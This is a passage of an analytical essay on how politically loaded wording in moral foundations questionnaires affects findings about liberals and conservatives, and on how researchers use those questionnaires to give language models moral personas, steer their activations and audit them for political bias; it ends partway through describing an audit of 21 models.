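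cov(score, conservatism) = cov(concern, conservatism) + ⅓ × cov(pride, conservatism)

Moral foundations theory makes a claim about how concern for loyalty relates to conservatism, but the loyalty score also reflects national pride. Wherever national pride is part of what people mean by being conservative, the score would correlate with conservatism even if liberals and conservatives cared equally about loyalty. From the correlation alone, we couldn't tell how much came from concern for loyalty and how much from national pride.

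Politically loaded wording is a problem for the claim that moral concerns come first and lead people to their politics, because testing that claim requires a measure of moral concern that doesn't already include political views. A campaign that only wants to predict votes can ignore the loaded wording.

Controlling for ideology doesn't fix the problem. Atari and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Sena Koleva and others, which found that MFQ scores predicted people's positions on culture-war issues even after controlling for ideology, religious attendance and interest in politics. But even among people who all call themselves "somewhat conservative", an answer about chastity should help predict what someone thinks of casual sex, because it contains information about their view of sex that the label leaves out.

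Some of the evidence that the questionnaire works has the same weakness. Atari and colleagues mention that sanctity scores correlate with religious attendance and with unfavorable attitudes to casual sex. These correlations are to be expected, because one sanctity item is about God and another is about chastity. Sanctity scores also correlate with sensitivity to disgust, but this evidence is less independent than it may seem, because two of the six items contain the word "disgusting".

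### Changing two items out of six

Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, point out that a person may value loyalty without being loyal to her country. They suggest that liberals might score higher than conservatives on an item about love for one's labor union instead of one's country.

An invented example illustrates how much changing the items could affect the results. Members of a left-wing union and of a conservative veterans' association answer the six loyalty items, each on the usual scale from 0 to 5. The two groups give similar answers to the four items about betrayal, disloyalty, family and teamwork, but differ on the two about their country. A researcher then replaces those two with items about unions.

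| Average answers (invented) | Union members | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Four unchanged items, added together | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Love for one's country | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Pride in the country's history | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| **Loyalty score with the country items** | **17.5** | **22.0** |
| Love for one's labor union | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Pride in the labor movement's history | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| **Loyalty score with the union items** | **21.0** | **17.0** |

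The veterans lead by 4.5 points on one version and trail by 4 on the other, although nobody's views have changed. With one item of each kind (love for country and love for union), the scores would be 19.5 and 20.0. This seemingly fair compromise depends on a decision to count countries and unions equally, which no calculation can justify. A researcher who wants to know who would volunteer in a war has good reason to prefer the country items.

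### Which authority people have in mind

An item can be loaded even if it doesn't name a group. Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014), in *Political Conservatives' Affinity for Obedience to Authority Is Loyal, Not Blind*, suspected that the word "authority" makes people think of conservatives. Jeremy Frimer had noticed the opposite case, a left-wing authority, on a cycling tour of Cuba, according to Live Science's *Liberals Don't Hate Authority After All*. At dinner with two Brazilian socialists, he wanted to ask why pictures of Che Guevara were still everywhere. The friend who was translating said he couldn't ask that without causing offense.

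Frimer and colleagues ran three studies. In the first two, the ideas of obedience and authority brought conservative authorities to mind. According to Live Science, participants listed authority figures and then the likely politics of each. In the third study, the researchers specified the authority. Conservatives viewed obeying conservative authorities, such as commanding officers, more positively in moral terms than liberals did, while liberals viewed obeying liberal authorities, such as environmentalists, more positively than conservatives did. The two sides agreed about neutral authorities, such as office managers.

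Frimer and colleagues conclude that obedience itself doesn't divide left from right. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Liberals Are as 'Obedient' to Authority as Conservatives*, they add that both Occupy Wall Street and the Tea Party have defied authorities.

The result about environmentalists is hard to interpret because environmentalists, unlike commanding officers, usually can't give orders and punish people who ignore them. Someone who says that people should obey environmentalists may simply mean that people should pollute less, in which case the answer measures support for a cause, as the item about national history does. Office managers are the better test because they do give orders and few people have political feelings about them.

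These findings raise a concern about the MFQ-30. Two of its authority items refer to respect for authority without specifying whose. The only item that specifies an authority is about a soldier who obeys a commanding officer's orders despite disagreeing with them, and commanding officers are one of Frimer and colleagues' examples of conservative authorities.

### Naming liberals and conservatives

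Voelkel and Brandt extended the test to all five foundations. In their first experiment, 542 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk were randomly assigned one of four versions of the MFQ. One version was the original. In each of the other three, every item referred to a single group, either liberals, conservatives or middle-class people, who served as the politically moderate group. In the liberal version, for example, "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became a statement that justice for people who are liberal is an important requirement.

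The slopes in the table show how many points the average answer rises with each step to the right on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. An asterisk marks slopes that could easily be zero.

| | Original wording | Middle-class people | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.04* | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.06* |
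| Sanctity | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.05* |

The political scale has six steps from end to end, so with the original wording, a very conservative person would score about 6 × 0.22 = 1.3 points higher on loyalty than a very liberal one. When the items were about liberals, the same person would score 0.6 points lower. Care was the exception, with a slightly negative slope (−0.06) that didn't clearly depend on the version.

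In the second experiment, 416 participants judged specific acts described in 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. In one vignette, a student says during class that her professor is a fool. Depending on the version, the professor was liberal, conservative or neither. For authority, the slope was 0.16 with the original vignettes, 0.20 when they mentioned conservatives and −0.05 (not clearly different from zero) when they mentioned liberals. This time, judgments about care also depended on the victim's politics. Conservatives were harsher than liberals about emotional harm to conservatives (0.16), and liberals were harsher about harm to liberals (−0.08).

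Voelkel and Brandt tested two strong hypotheses against each other. The first was that left and right simply have different moral values, in which case it shouldn't matter whom the items mention. The second was that people are only defending their own side, in which case the differences should vanish when the items mention a moderate group and reverse when they mention the opposing one. Neither prediction held up. Endorsement of the binding foundations still rose clearly with conservatism when the items were about middle-class people, and naming liberals usually flattened that slope without reversing it.

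For a rough idea of how much each process contributes, suppose that naming liberals pulls the slope down as much as naming conservatives pushes it up. The midpoint between the two then estimates the difference that remains when group feeling cancels out. For loyalty in the first experiment it is

(0.26 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.08

compared with 0.22 for the original wording. Doing the same for all three binding foundations in both experiments gives midpoints between about 35% and 80% of the original slopes. The assumption is crude, but on this estimate a real difference survives in every case.

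It is less clear how much of the original gap comes from loaded wording. Voelkel and Brandt found no statistically significant difference between the original questionnaire and the middle-class version, and they infer that respondents didn't clearly associate the original items with ideological groups. That inference seems too strong, because the experiment had only about 135 people per version. With middle-class people as the target, the slopes were 45% lower for loyalty, 41% lower for authority and 24% lower for sanctity, and a sample that small can reliably detect large changes but not changes of this size. The results are compatible with anything from no effect of the original wording to a substantial one.

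Adding a group to an item can also change what the item measures. Voelkel and Brandt acknowledge that their altered loyalty items may have measured how much people like liberals or conservatives. This may also be why their results don't quite match those of Frimer and colleagues, who found no political difference over neutral authorities. An altered MFQ still contains questions about tradition and sex roles, while Frimer and colleagues asked only about obedience.

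In a 2018 survey experiment, the political scientist David Ciuk reached the compatible conclusion that political and ideological framing affects how strongly people endorse the foundations.

### How much of the gap survives other questions

If the wording of the MFQ inflates the gap between left and right, the gap should shrink when people answer different questions. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov tested this for a group of political scientists, with samples weighted to represent each country. It showed pairs of vignettes to 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States and asked which act was more wrong. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. In April 2023, another 2,321 Americans compared pairs of MFQ-30 items, choosing the statement they agreed with more or the consideration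 more relevant to their moral thinking.

People on the left and right ranked the vignettes almost identically, with a correlation of .94 in Britain and .91 in the United States. For the MFQ items, the correlation was only .37. Between Americans who called themselves strongly liberal and those who called themselves strongly conservative, the correlation was .82 for the vignettes and .05 for the MFQ items, though the .05 figure is very uncertain.

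These correlations make the contrast look larger than it is. A correlation between two groups' rankings depends on how much the items differ from one another, as well as on how much the groups disagree. Suppose that each group's view of an item is a shared judgment plus a deviation of its own, and that the deviations have a variance of 1. Then

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + 1)

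If some acts are far worse than others, the shared variance might be 10, which gives 10/11 = .91. If the items are all about equally important, it might be 0.6, which gives 0.6/1.6 = .38. These values are invented, but they come close to the American results with the same amount of disagreement in both cases. The vignettes did vary much more in severity than the MFQ items varied in importance, which probably explains part of the difference.

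Loaded wording can't account for all of the relation between ideology and the moral foundations. The estimated weight of each foundation changed less with ideology in the vignettes than in the questionnaires, except for loyalty, where the change was about the same. For fairness and sanctity, the vignettes showed essentially no relation with ideology.

The sanctity result conflicts with Voelkel and Brandt's second experiment, where conservatives rated sanctity violations more harshly even in the original vignettes (slope 0.23). The difference in format may explain part of the conflict. Conservatives in that experiment were at least slightly harsher on all five foundations, with an average slope of 0.15. A general tendency to judge harshly raises ratings but can't affect which of two acts someone picks as worse. Comparing pairs would therefore leave only the extra 0.08 for sanctity, which is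 much harder to detect.

The YouGov experiments show that the choice of questions makes a large difference. They don't isolate the effect of political wording, because the vignettes also describe particular acts, whereas the MFQ asks about general principles. The vignettes' designers avoided political content, but a liberal who calls purity irrelevant in principle and then condemns a particular degrading act may be reacting to the detail, not to the absence of words like "chastity". To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the existing items with general principles written without political content.

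The researchers anticipated the complaint that apolitical vignettes hide political differences. They replied that people's answers to a question about a topic like abortion might come from their party rather than from a moral intuition. That is a fair reason to leave such topics out of a test of intuitions, but it means the near-perfect agreement applies to acts the parties don't fight about.

Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Competing moral minds*, measured moral disagreement with two other strategies. In six tests with American adults, left and right still differed, but by less than they do on the MFQ. This fits what Voelkel and Brandt found with a moderate target group.

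### Should a loyalty scale mention the country?

A defender of the MFQ can accept most of these results and still want to keep some of the items. For many people, their country is the largest group they belong to and the only one that might require them to die for it, so a loyalty scale that didn't mention countries would leave out one of the most demanding kinds of loyalty. Sexual restraint has also been central to purity in many religious traditions since long before the Democratic and Republican parties existed.

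A correlation with politics does not show that an item is bad. If moral concerns shape people's politics, as the theory holds, then scores on accurate measures of those concerns should differ between left and right. A researcher who threw out every item on which the two sides differ would be certain to find that they agree. That is as circular as using items that measure conservatism to show that conservatives value loyalty more.

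This is a good defense of the items about love of country and chastity if the scale also covers loyalties and taboos that matter to other people. Voelkel and Brandt mention research on the Keystone XL oil pipeline, in which liberals wanted to protect the sanctity of the earth and conservatives appealed to fairness. A sanctity scale that covered polluted rivers as well as chastity would include something each side cares about. The defense works less well for the item about sex roles, because someone can agree with it without respecting people in charge.

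Behavior could help settle doubtful cases. If people who are proud of their country's history also stand by friends and colleagues even when doing so hurts them, the item measures loyalty in general. If the item predicts their views on immigration but not how they treat their friends, "national pride" would be a more accurate name for what it measures.

Voelkel and Brandt propose balancing the groups that items mention, but asking everyone about ten groups would take 300 questions (6 items × 5 foundations × 10 groups). They also suggest a shorter version that asks people only about the group they like least, because being fair to your own side takes little virtue. This would test fairness very well, but it makes less sense for loyalty, since hardly anyone thinks they owe loyalty to the group they most dislike.

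### What the MFQ-2 changed

The revision removed several of the most obvious problems. Atari and colleagues began with more than a hundred candidate statements, none of which concerned pride in the country's history, separate roles for men and women, obedience to a commanding officer, God's approval or rich children's inheritances. They also split fairness into equality and proportionality, which gave the shopkeeper a scale on which he can score high.

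The researchers discarded some openly political candidate items early on, including one that called for free health care and one about letting lazy people suffer the consequences. They decided what to drop based on each item's statistics, its phrasing, its overlap with other items, and agreement among themselves.

Other loaded statements were still among the 73 candidates in a factor analysis of answers from 971 people in India, the United States and Iran. They included statements about chastity and admiration for people who stay virgins until marriage, as well as statements that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money and that society would have fewer problems if people had the same income. The income statements measure belief in equality fairly directly, but in most countries they are also left-wing opinions about the economy. Separating equality from proportionality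 makes it clearer which idea of fairness a person holds, but it doesn't make either scale politically neutral.

The factor analysis also shows how a careful statistical procedure can narrow a concept. Each statement's loading indicates how closely it goes with a group of statements that people tend to answer similarly. The group corresponding to loyalty had seven statements, all about the respondent's country, with loadings from .55 to .93. The statement with the highest loading was about feeling angry when someone insults the country. A statement about staying loyal to family members who do wrong had a loading of only .11 for the same group.

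Purity narrowed in a similar way. Four of the five statements with the highest loadings were about sex, and the other was about foul language.

People give similar answers to seven statements about the same country, so those statements make a very consistent scale. Researchers who choose items mainly for consistency will tend to keep the ones about the country and drop the ones about families, friends and workmates. The new scale will then measure patriotism, even though it will be more reliable than the old one.

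## Giving a model a moral profile by prompt or by steering

AI researchers often use questionnaire items and foundation scores to give a model a moral profile, so the profile also includes any political content in those items. The usual method, persona conditioning, prompts a model to answer as a described person or as someone with stated values. A newer method, steering, changes the model's internal activations as it generates an answer. Both methods can change a model's foundation scores, but the resulting profile may not resemble that of any real group of people.

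### How persona conditioning works

Suppose a researcher wants a model to answer the MFQ as a retired Polish nurse would. She writes a prompt containing a short description of the nurse, an instruction to play that person, one item from the questionnaire, and the scale from 0 to 5. The model replies with a number. She uses a new prompt for each item so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, she repeats the questionnaire several times and averages the ratings for each foundation. The prompts don't change the model permanently, and without the description it goes back to its usual answers.

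The description can also be just a label, such as "politically conservative", or a list of foundation scores. A chatbot company might use such descriptions to tailor its advice to users with different values, which is the aim of steerable pluralism. Some researchers want to use them to study the models themselves or to simulate people who are hard to survey.

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, simulated chief executives of drug companies. They collected interviews, news articles and annual-report speeches for 25 executives, and a text-analysis program scored each executive from 0 to 10 on each foundation. They then put the scores in prompts and had the virtual executives take the MFQ. The answers correlated with the supplied scores between .60 and .67 for four foundations, but only .18 for authority. When the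 prompts supplied the executives' own words instead of the scores, the correlations were generally low, although the program had calculated the scores from those same words. The higher correlations therefore mainly show that a model can answer in line with a score in its prompt, and are not evidence that the real executives would have given these answers.

### An early test with charity

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, were among the first to use prompts to make a model favor particular moral foundations. They tested sentences on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and for each foundation kept the sentence that raised it most relative to the others. They then added each chosen sentence to a prompt asking the model to donate to the charity Save the Children. The average donation was $93 with no added sentence, $88 with the care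 sentence ("You do not like to cause harm") and $145 with the loyalty sentence ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country").

This shows that a sentence about values can change what a model does on an unrelated task. It doesn't show that loyalty makes a model generous, because the loyalty sentence also describes someone willing to make enormous sacrifices, while the care sentence describes someone who only avoids doing harm. The sentence that raised purity the most was that some people are more important than others, which has little to do with purity.

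Telling GPT-3 that it was politically conservative cut the average donation to $24, mostly because it often gave nothing. Yet the loyalty and authority sentences had raised donations, and Abdulhai and colleagues cite research in which American conservatives gave more than liberals. The conservative prompt also made GPT-3's foundation scores less like those of human conservatives than with no prompt, partly because it put too little weight on fairness. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned "a sort of caricature" of conservatism from its training data.

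### Steady answers and flexible answers

A persona is of little use if the model plays it differently every time or plays every persona the same way. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 models from six families for both problems in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 100 personas and asked each of the 30 MFQ items 10 times per persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model.

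For persona *p* and question *q*, let μ(*p*, *q*) be the average of the ten ratings and σ(*p*, *q*) their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. Moral robustness, *R*, is high when a model gives the same persona the same ratings each time:

σ̄ = average of σ(*p*, *q*) over all personas and questions

*R* = 1/σ̄

Moral susceptibility, *S*, is high when different personas get different ratings. If μ̄(*q*) is the average of μ(*p*, *q*) across the personas, then

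τ(*q*) = √(average over personas of (μ(*p*, *q*) − μ̄(*q*))²)

*S* = average of τ(*q*) over all questions

Suppose a model rates respect for authority three times as each of two personas, giving 3, 4 and 5 as a colonel and 1, 1 and 1 as a punk singer. The standard deviations are 1 and 0, so their average σ̄ is 0.5 and *R* = 2. The average ratings are 4 and 1, each 1.5 from their midpoint, so *S* = 1.5.

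These are the ranges within each family:

| Family | Robustness *R* | Average variation σ̄ | Susceptibility *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 33 times as high as the least robust ones. This ratio overstates the gap, because *R* is a reciprocal and magnifies differences between small numbers. A standard deviation of 0.3 is roughly what results if one rating in ten is a point off. Even Grok's ratings varied much less between repetitions than between personas.

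The ratings would have varied more at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely answer. Costa and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.1. When they raised it for OpenAI's models, robustness fell rapidly and susceptibility changed less.

They found that a model's family accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), while its size makes no systematic difference. They infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, when a company adjusts the behavior of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. That is plausible, but models in one family often share training text and design as well. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be a better test.

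They infer that susceptibility comes from pre-training, the earlier stage, because susceptibility differs little between models and has no clear link to model family. This inference is weaker because family still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and 15 models are too few to rule out a real effect of that size.

Susceptibility also varied by foundation, which the averages don't show. Personas changed Llama 4 Scout's answers about loyalty, authority and sanctity far more than its answers about care and fairness. Its susceptibility was 0.32 for care and 0.34 for fairness, but 0.67 on average over all five foundations, so the average for the other three, the binding foundations, must have been about 0.9. This may be realistic, since people also differ less on care and fairness, but the study didn't compare the personas' answers with people's. Robustness measures consistency,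 not accuracy, so a model that gave the Polish nurse the same wrong profile every time would still get a perfect robustness score.

### From moral answers to political positions

Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, used MFQ items to create the personas and then asked about politics. They tested 12 models, nine with openly available weights and three from OpenAI, in the following way:

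1. Take the six MFQ items for one foundation and mark them all "agree" (or "relevant").
2. Show the model these answers as a description of its own moral orientation.
3. Ask for its opinion on each of the 62 propositions in the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on two axes from −10 to 10. One runs from the economic left to the economic right, the other from libertarian to authoritarian.
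4. Repeat with all six items marked "disagree" (or "not relevant"), and subtract the second position from the first.

In another version, the prompt contained no items and only described the model as a person who strongly endorses, or rejects, the foundation. The table gives the average shifts from rejecting a foundation to endorsing it. Negative numbers are shifts to the left or towards libertarianism.

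| | Economic, from MFQ answers | Social, from MFQ answers | Economic, from the name alone | Social, from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.8 | −3.7 | −7.3 | −5.5 |
| Fairness | −6.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 | −4.3 |
| Loyalty | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Authority | 2.9 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| Sanctity | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

The directions of the shifts match what Graham, Haidt and Nosek found in people. The shifts grew when the researchers asked the model to act as a political strategist and pick the position most likely to appeal to a voter with those MFQ answers. With that prompt, authority moved the average social position by 9.3 points.

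These effects are huge, partly because the comparison is extreme. When the models endorsed care, their average position (economic axis first) was (−4.8, −4.0). When they rejected authority, their average was almost the same, at (−4.1, −4.5). Rejecting care put them near the center, at (1.0, −0.3). But someone who rejects all six care items thinks that cruelty and emotional suffering have no bearing on right and wrong. Few people of any party think that, so the care shift is weak evidence of how ordinary liberals and conservatives differ.

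Yuan and colleagues also gave the moral and political questions to 100 people from Britain and the United States, but only for two ethical theories, utilitarianism and deontology, and not for the moral foundations. People who leaned towards utilitarian answers were 0.8 points further right economically and 1.9 points more authoritarian than those who didn't. For utilitarianism, the models shifted in the same directions, by 2.4 and 2.0 points. Their economic shift was three times as large as the difference among people.

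### What the political shifts prove

Some of the MFQ items and political propositions are nearly the same question. A model that has "agreed" that chastity is an important virtue is then asked whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral, and one that is "proud" of its country's history is asked whether such pride is foolish. The authority items include one on separate roles for men and women, and the political test includes one on whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker. A model that answers consistently will move towards the authoritarian end on these propositions, whether or not it connects authority in general with politics.

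The version that only names the foundation is a partial control, because it leaves out the loaded items. The shifts persisted in this version, and for the binding foundations they grew on the social axis, so the wording of the items can't be the whole explanation. But the models were very likely trained on many summaries of moral foundations theory, which link the binding foundations to conservatism. A model told that it endorses "the moral foundation of authority" may just be reproducing that link.

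A third possibility is that seeing six "agree" answers makes a model more likely to agree with whatever comes next. This can't explain the results for care and fairness, where endorsement moved models the other way. But it might inflate the shifts for the binding foundations, since agreement is the authoritarian answer to many of the social propositions.

A better control would use four sets of conditioning statements, none of which names a foundation. For loyalty, one set could be about the respondent's country, another about a labor union, a third about everyday loyalty, such as keeping a friend's secret or staying with a losing team, and a fourth could make neutral claims about the weather. The researchers would also remove any political proposition that independent raters judged too similar to a conditioning statement.

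Let *L* be the effect of loyalty in general, *C* the effect of political content, and *A* the effect of having just agreed. If the union statements pull left as strongly as the country statements pull right, the shifts on the social axis might look like this (the numbers are invented):

country: *L* + *C* + *A* = 5.0

union: *L* − *C* + *A* = −1.0

everyday loyalty: *L* + *A* = 2.0

weather: *A* = 0.5

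Then *L* = 1.5 and *C* = 3.0, so general loyalty would account for less than a third of the shift from the country statements. The four results also provide a check on the assumption about the unions, because there are only three unknowns. If everyday loyalty gave 4.0 instead of 2.0, the assumption would be wrong.

If *L* were well above zero, it would mean that the model associates loyal people with authoritarian politics. To find out whether loyalty leads people toward authoritarian politics, researchers would have to study people.

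### Steering from the inside

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, changed models' answers without describing a persona. As a model reads, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use to work out the next word. The researchers looked for a pattern in those numbers that goes with each foundation. For care, the method is roughly this:

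1. Collect about 200 one-sentence violations of care and about 200 breaches of mere social norms. The researchers started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, had another model write more in the same style, and had experts review them.
2. Give each sentence to the model and record the activations at its last word.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, rescaled to length 1, is the care direction *v*.
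4. While the model answers a questionnaire item, replace its activations *h* at one layer with *h* + α*v*. A positive α should make it express more concern with care, and a negative α less.

In a model with only two numbers per layer, activations might average (3, 1) for care sentences and (1, 1) for social-norm sentences. The difference would be (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 would give the direction (1, 0). Steering with α = 0.5 would add (0.5, 0), turning an activation of (2, 4) into (2.5, 4). Real models have thousands of numbers per layer.

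The study covered 14 models, including seven base models with pre-training only. In all seven, the direction for each of the five foundations separated human-labeled Reddit posts about that foundation from a social-norm baseline, although the weakest separations were slight. The researchers conclude that models learn these distinctions from text before any company trains them to behave well.

Steering moved MFQ-2 scores roughly in proportion to α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. However, the researchers chose the layer for each combination by looking for a strong, steady response on the same questionnaire, so the result means that nearly every combination had at least one layer where steering worked. The effects could also be small. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope is 1.42, and the largest change the researchers made was 0.2 of the activations'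 usual size, which gives a shift of 1.42 × 0.2 ≈ 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A well-chosen persona can shift scores much more. One of Costa and colleagues' personas had an average authority score of 4.6, compared with about 2.6 for the same models without a persona.

Post-training also changed how strongly models responded to steering. The slope for Llama-3.1-8B had been only 0.41 before post-training, while in the Qwen models post-training cut the response to between a quarter and a half of its earlier strength. Steering is different from role-play, but these changes are a reason to doubt that a model's moral flexibility comes almost entirely from pre-training.

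Yu and colleagues also tried to steer models' political views. They built a direction that runs from authority to care, which should make a model describe itself as more liberal. On a single question about political views, only four of the 14 models moved that way, while four showed no meaningful change and six became slightly more conservative. The researchers suggest that one question is a noisy measure and that post-training discourages models from stating their politics. But four of the six models that became more conservative were base models, which had no post-training. The same steering worked better on a questionnaire about other personal values, where 76% of the shifts were as predicted.

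The models' political answers shifted a lot when a prompt described moral views, but only a little when researchers changed the activations directly. The two studies used different models and different political questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But we would expect this difference if much of the shift from prompting comes from the words in the prompts.

### Does the structure inside a model support pluralism?

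Yu and colleagues think their results bear on the dispute between moral foundations theory and Kurt Gray's harm-based account of morality. Models distinguish the foundations instead of collapsing them into one scale of harm, which the researchers call "computational support" for pluralism.

The method makes that conclusion too easy to reach. The results show that models can tell the categories apart, but not that there are five of them. Subtracting averages will produce a direction for almost any two sets of sentences that differ in subject, such as kitchens and gardens. The researchers sorted the vignettes into five foundations beforehand, so they were bound to get five directions. If they had added vignettes about social justice or *qeirat*, they would probably have found directions for those too.

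Gray can also accept that models distinguish between different kinds of moral violation. Incest and treason involve different people, places and words, but a monist can still say that people condemn both because they see harm in them. A more relevant experiment would remove the harm direction from a model's activations while it judges sanctity violations. The result would favor Gray's view, at least as an account of the model, if the model stopped condemning the violations, and would favor the pluralists if it went on condemning them as before.

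It is also unclear whether the directions capture moral concerns at all. The researchers broke them down into narrower patterns, called features, and looked at the web text that activated each one most strongly. Some features fit very well, such as the one for descriptions of atrocities that they assigned to care. But the features they assigned to authority include one for polite, expert-sounding answers to questions and one for job titles such as "assistant professor". These relate to authority in the everyday sense, but have very little to do with moral questions such as whether a student should respect her teacher.

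If better experiments confirmed the five categories, the result would be indirect evidence that people write about morality in several distinct ways, and perhaps think about it that way too, because models learn from what people write. This would support descriptive pluralism, but it would be odd to treat the model as further evidence of which values are right, since it learned its distinctions from the people whose intuitions we were already weighing. Yu and colleagues warn against treating their results as claims about which morality is correct.

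### A group or a stereotype of it?

Researchers have to compare a persona's answers with a group's own answers to find out whether the persona represents the group. Münker (2025) made this comparison for 12 open-weight models in *Political Bias in LLMs*. He told each model that it was politically and ethically liberal, moderate or conservative, or gave it no persona, and had it fill in the MFQ 50 times in each condition. He then measured how far the models' profiles were from those of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples: 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans.

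On average, liberal personas were closer to human liberals (a distance of 0.67) than conservative personas were to human conservatives (0.97), and the fit was worse for South Koreans than for Americans. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Münker's detailed results also show that in at least eight of the 12 models, the moderate persona was closer to American conservatives than the conservative persona was. For Llama 3 70B, the moderate persona was 0.86 from American conservatives, while the conservative persona was 1.50 from them, 1.85 from moderates and 2.22 from liberals. This is consistent with the model playing someone more conservative than actual conservatives, although distances alone can't prove it.

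The comparison has some problems. The anonymous internet users come from Graham, Haidt and Nosek's first study, which didn't use the full MFQ, so the American sample is the better benchmark. In the example prompt, Münker lists ratings from 0 to 5 but then asks for a number from 1 to 5, which would discourage models from answering 0. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a one-word label is a very thin description of a persona.

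Models also misjudge the moral views of whole countries. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* compares GPT models' estimates of the average person in 48 countries with survey answers from 93,198 people. The models tended to overestimate concern with care and underestimate concern with purity. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* that models estimated the views of Western societies more accurately and stereotyped non-Western ones, especially in the Middle East.

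A model can produce a stereotype even if it knows the facts about a group. Suppose that 60% of conservatives and 45% of liberals in some country agree that chastity is an important virtue, and that a model has learned these percentages exactly. If it would agree with probability *p* at a temperature of 1, then at temperature *T* it agrees with probability

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

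At the temperature of 0.1 that Costa and colleagues used, the conservative persona would agree 98% of the time and the liberal persona 12% of the time, which widens the gap from 15 points to 86. Yuan and colleagues had their open models always choose the most likely answer, which would widen it to 100 points. This may partly explain why the political shifts in their study were so large, even though foundation scores in people are only loosely linked to politics.

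Raising the temperature to 1 would restore the right percentages for each item, but it wouldn't necessarily produce believable people. If the model draws each answer separately, a simulated person might call chastity essential in one answer and dismiss purity in the next. For a survey simulation, it would be better to start with many personas based on real respondents and check the spread of their answers and how the answers correlate, as well as the averages.

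On this evidence, a model given only a political label produces something closer to a stereotype of the group than to the group's real answers. Fuller descriptions may help, but only a comparison with real answers can show whether they do. The problem is worst for people who don't fit the usual pattern, such as Black Democrats who value authority and sanctity.

An adviser can often ask instead of guessing. If a chatbot knows only that the woman whose brother stole money is conservative, it should ask her how much family loyalty matters to her before it tells her what a conservative would do.

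## Using moral foundations to test models for political bias

Most people who use a chatbot never give it a persona, so they get its default answers. To find out whether those answers lean left or right, researchers give models a moral foundations questionnaire without a persona and compare the scores with people's. These audits usually find that recent models score higher than people on care and fairness, and lower on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Calling this a political bias takes further argument, because the auditor has to make a judgment at every step.

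### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new chatbot leans left.

1. She chooses an instrument, such as the MFQ or the MFV. She has to decide whether the model's principles or its judgments of particular acts matter more, and whether the theory's list covers the disagreements she cares about.
2. She puts each question to the model several times. She has to decide on the wording, the order of the answer options, and whether the model may reason before it answers.
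3. She scores the answers, usually by averaging them for each foundation. She has to decide what to do about refusals and about politically loaded items, such as the one on pride in the country's history.
4. She compares the scores with a human baseline, and has to decide whose answers to use.
5. She interprets the difference. If she calls it a bias, she implies that the model ought to have been closer to those people.

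Before scoring anything, an auditor should also check that the model is responding to the questions at all. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* used the questionnaire's two attention questions for this. About 92% of the Norwegian respondents passed. Of six open-weight models, three did at least as well and three failed. One of the three that passed, Qwen3-8B, fell from 99% to 30% when the researchers reversed the scale so that 1 was the top answer, which suggests that it had been choosing numbers without regard to their labels. Some of the models that failed gave flat answers that looked close to the human average, so an auditor who skipped this check could mistake a model that isn't responding to the questions for a moderate one.

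### Twenty-one models and the American average

The fullest audit with the vignettes is *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, by Peter Kirgis. He asked 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to rate how wrong the act in each of 116 vignettes was on the usual scale, with a separate request for each vignette. For most models, he averaged ten answers per vignette. For xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, he averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. His human baseline was the average rating Americans gave each vignette when the designers tested the set, in a sample he describes as nationally representative.

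For a foundation *f* and a provider *p*, let *s*(*q*, *p*) be the provider's rating of vignette *q* and *h*(*q*) the average human rating. The difference is

Δ(*f*, *p*) = average of (*s*(*q*, *p*) − *h*(*q*)) over the vignettes for *f*

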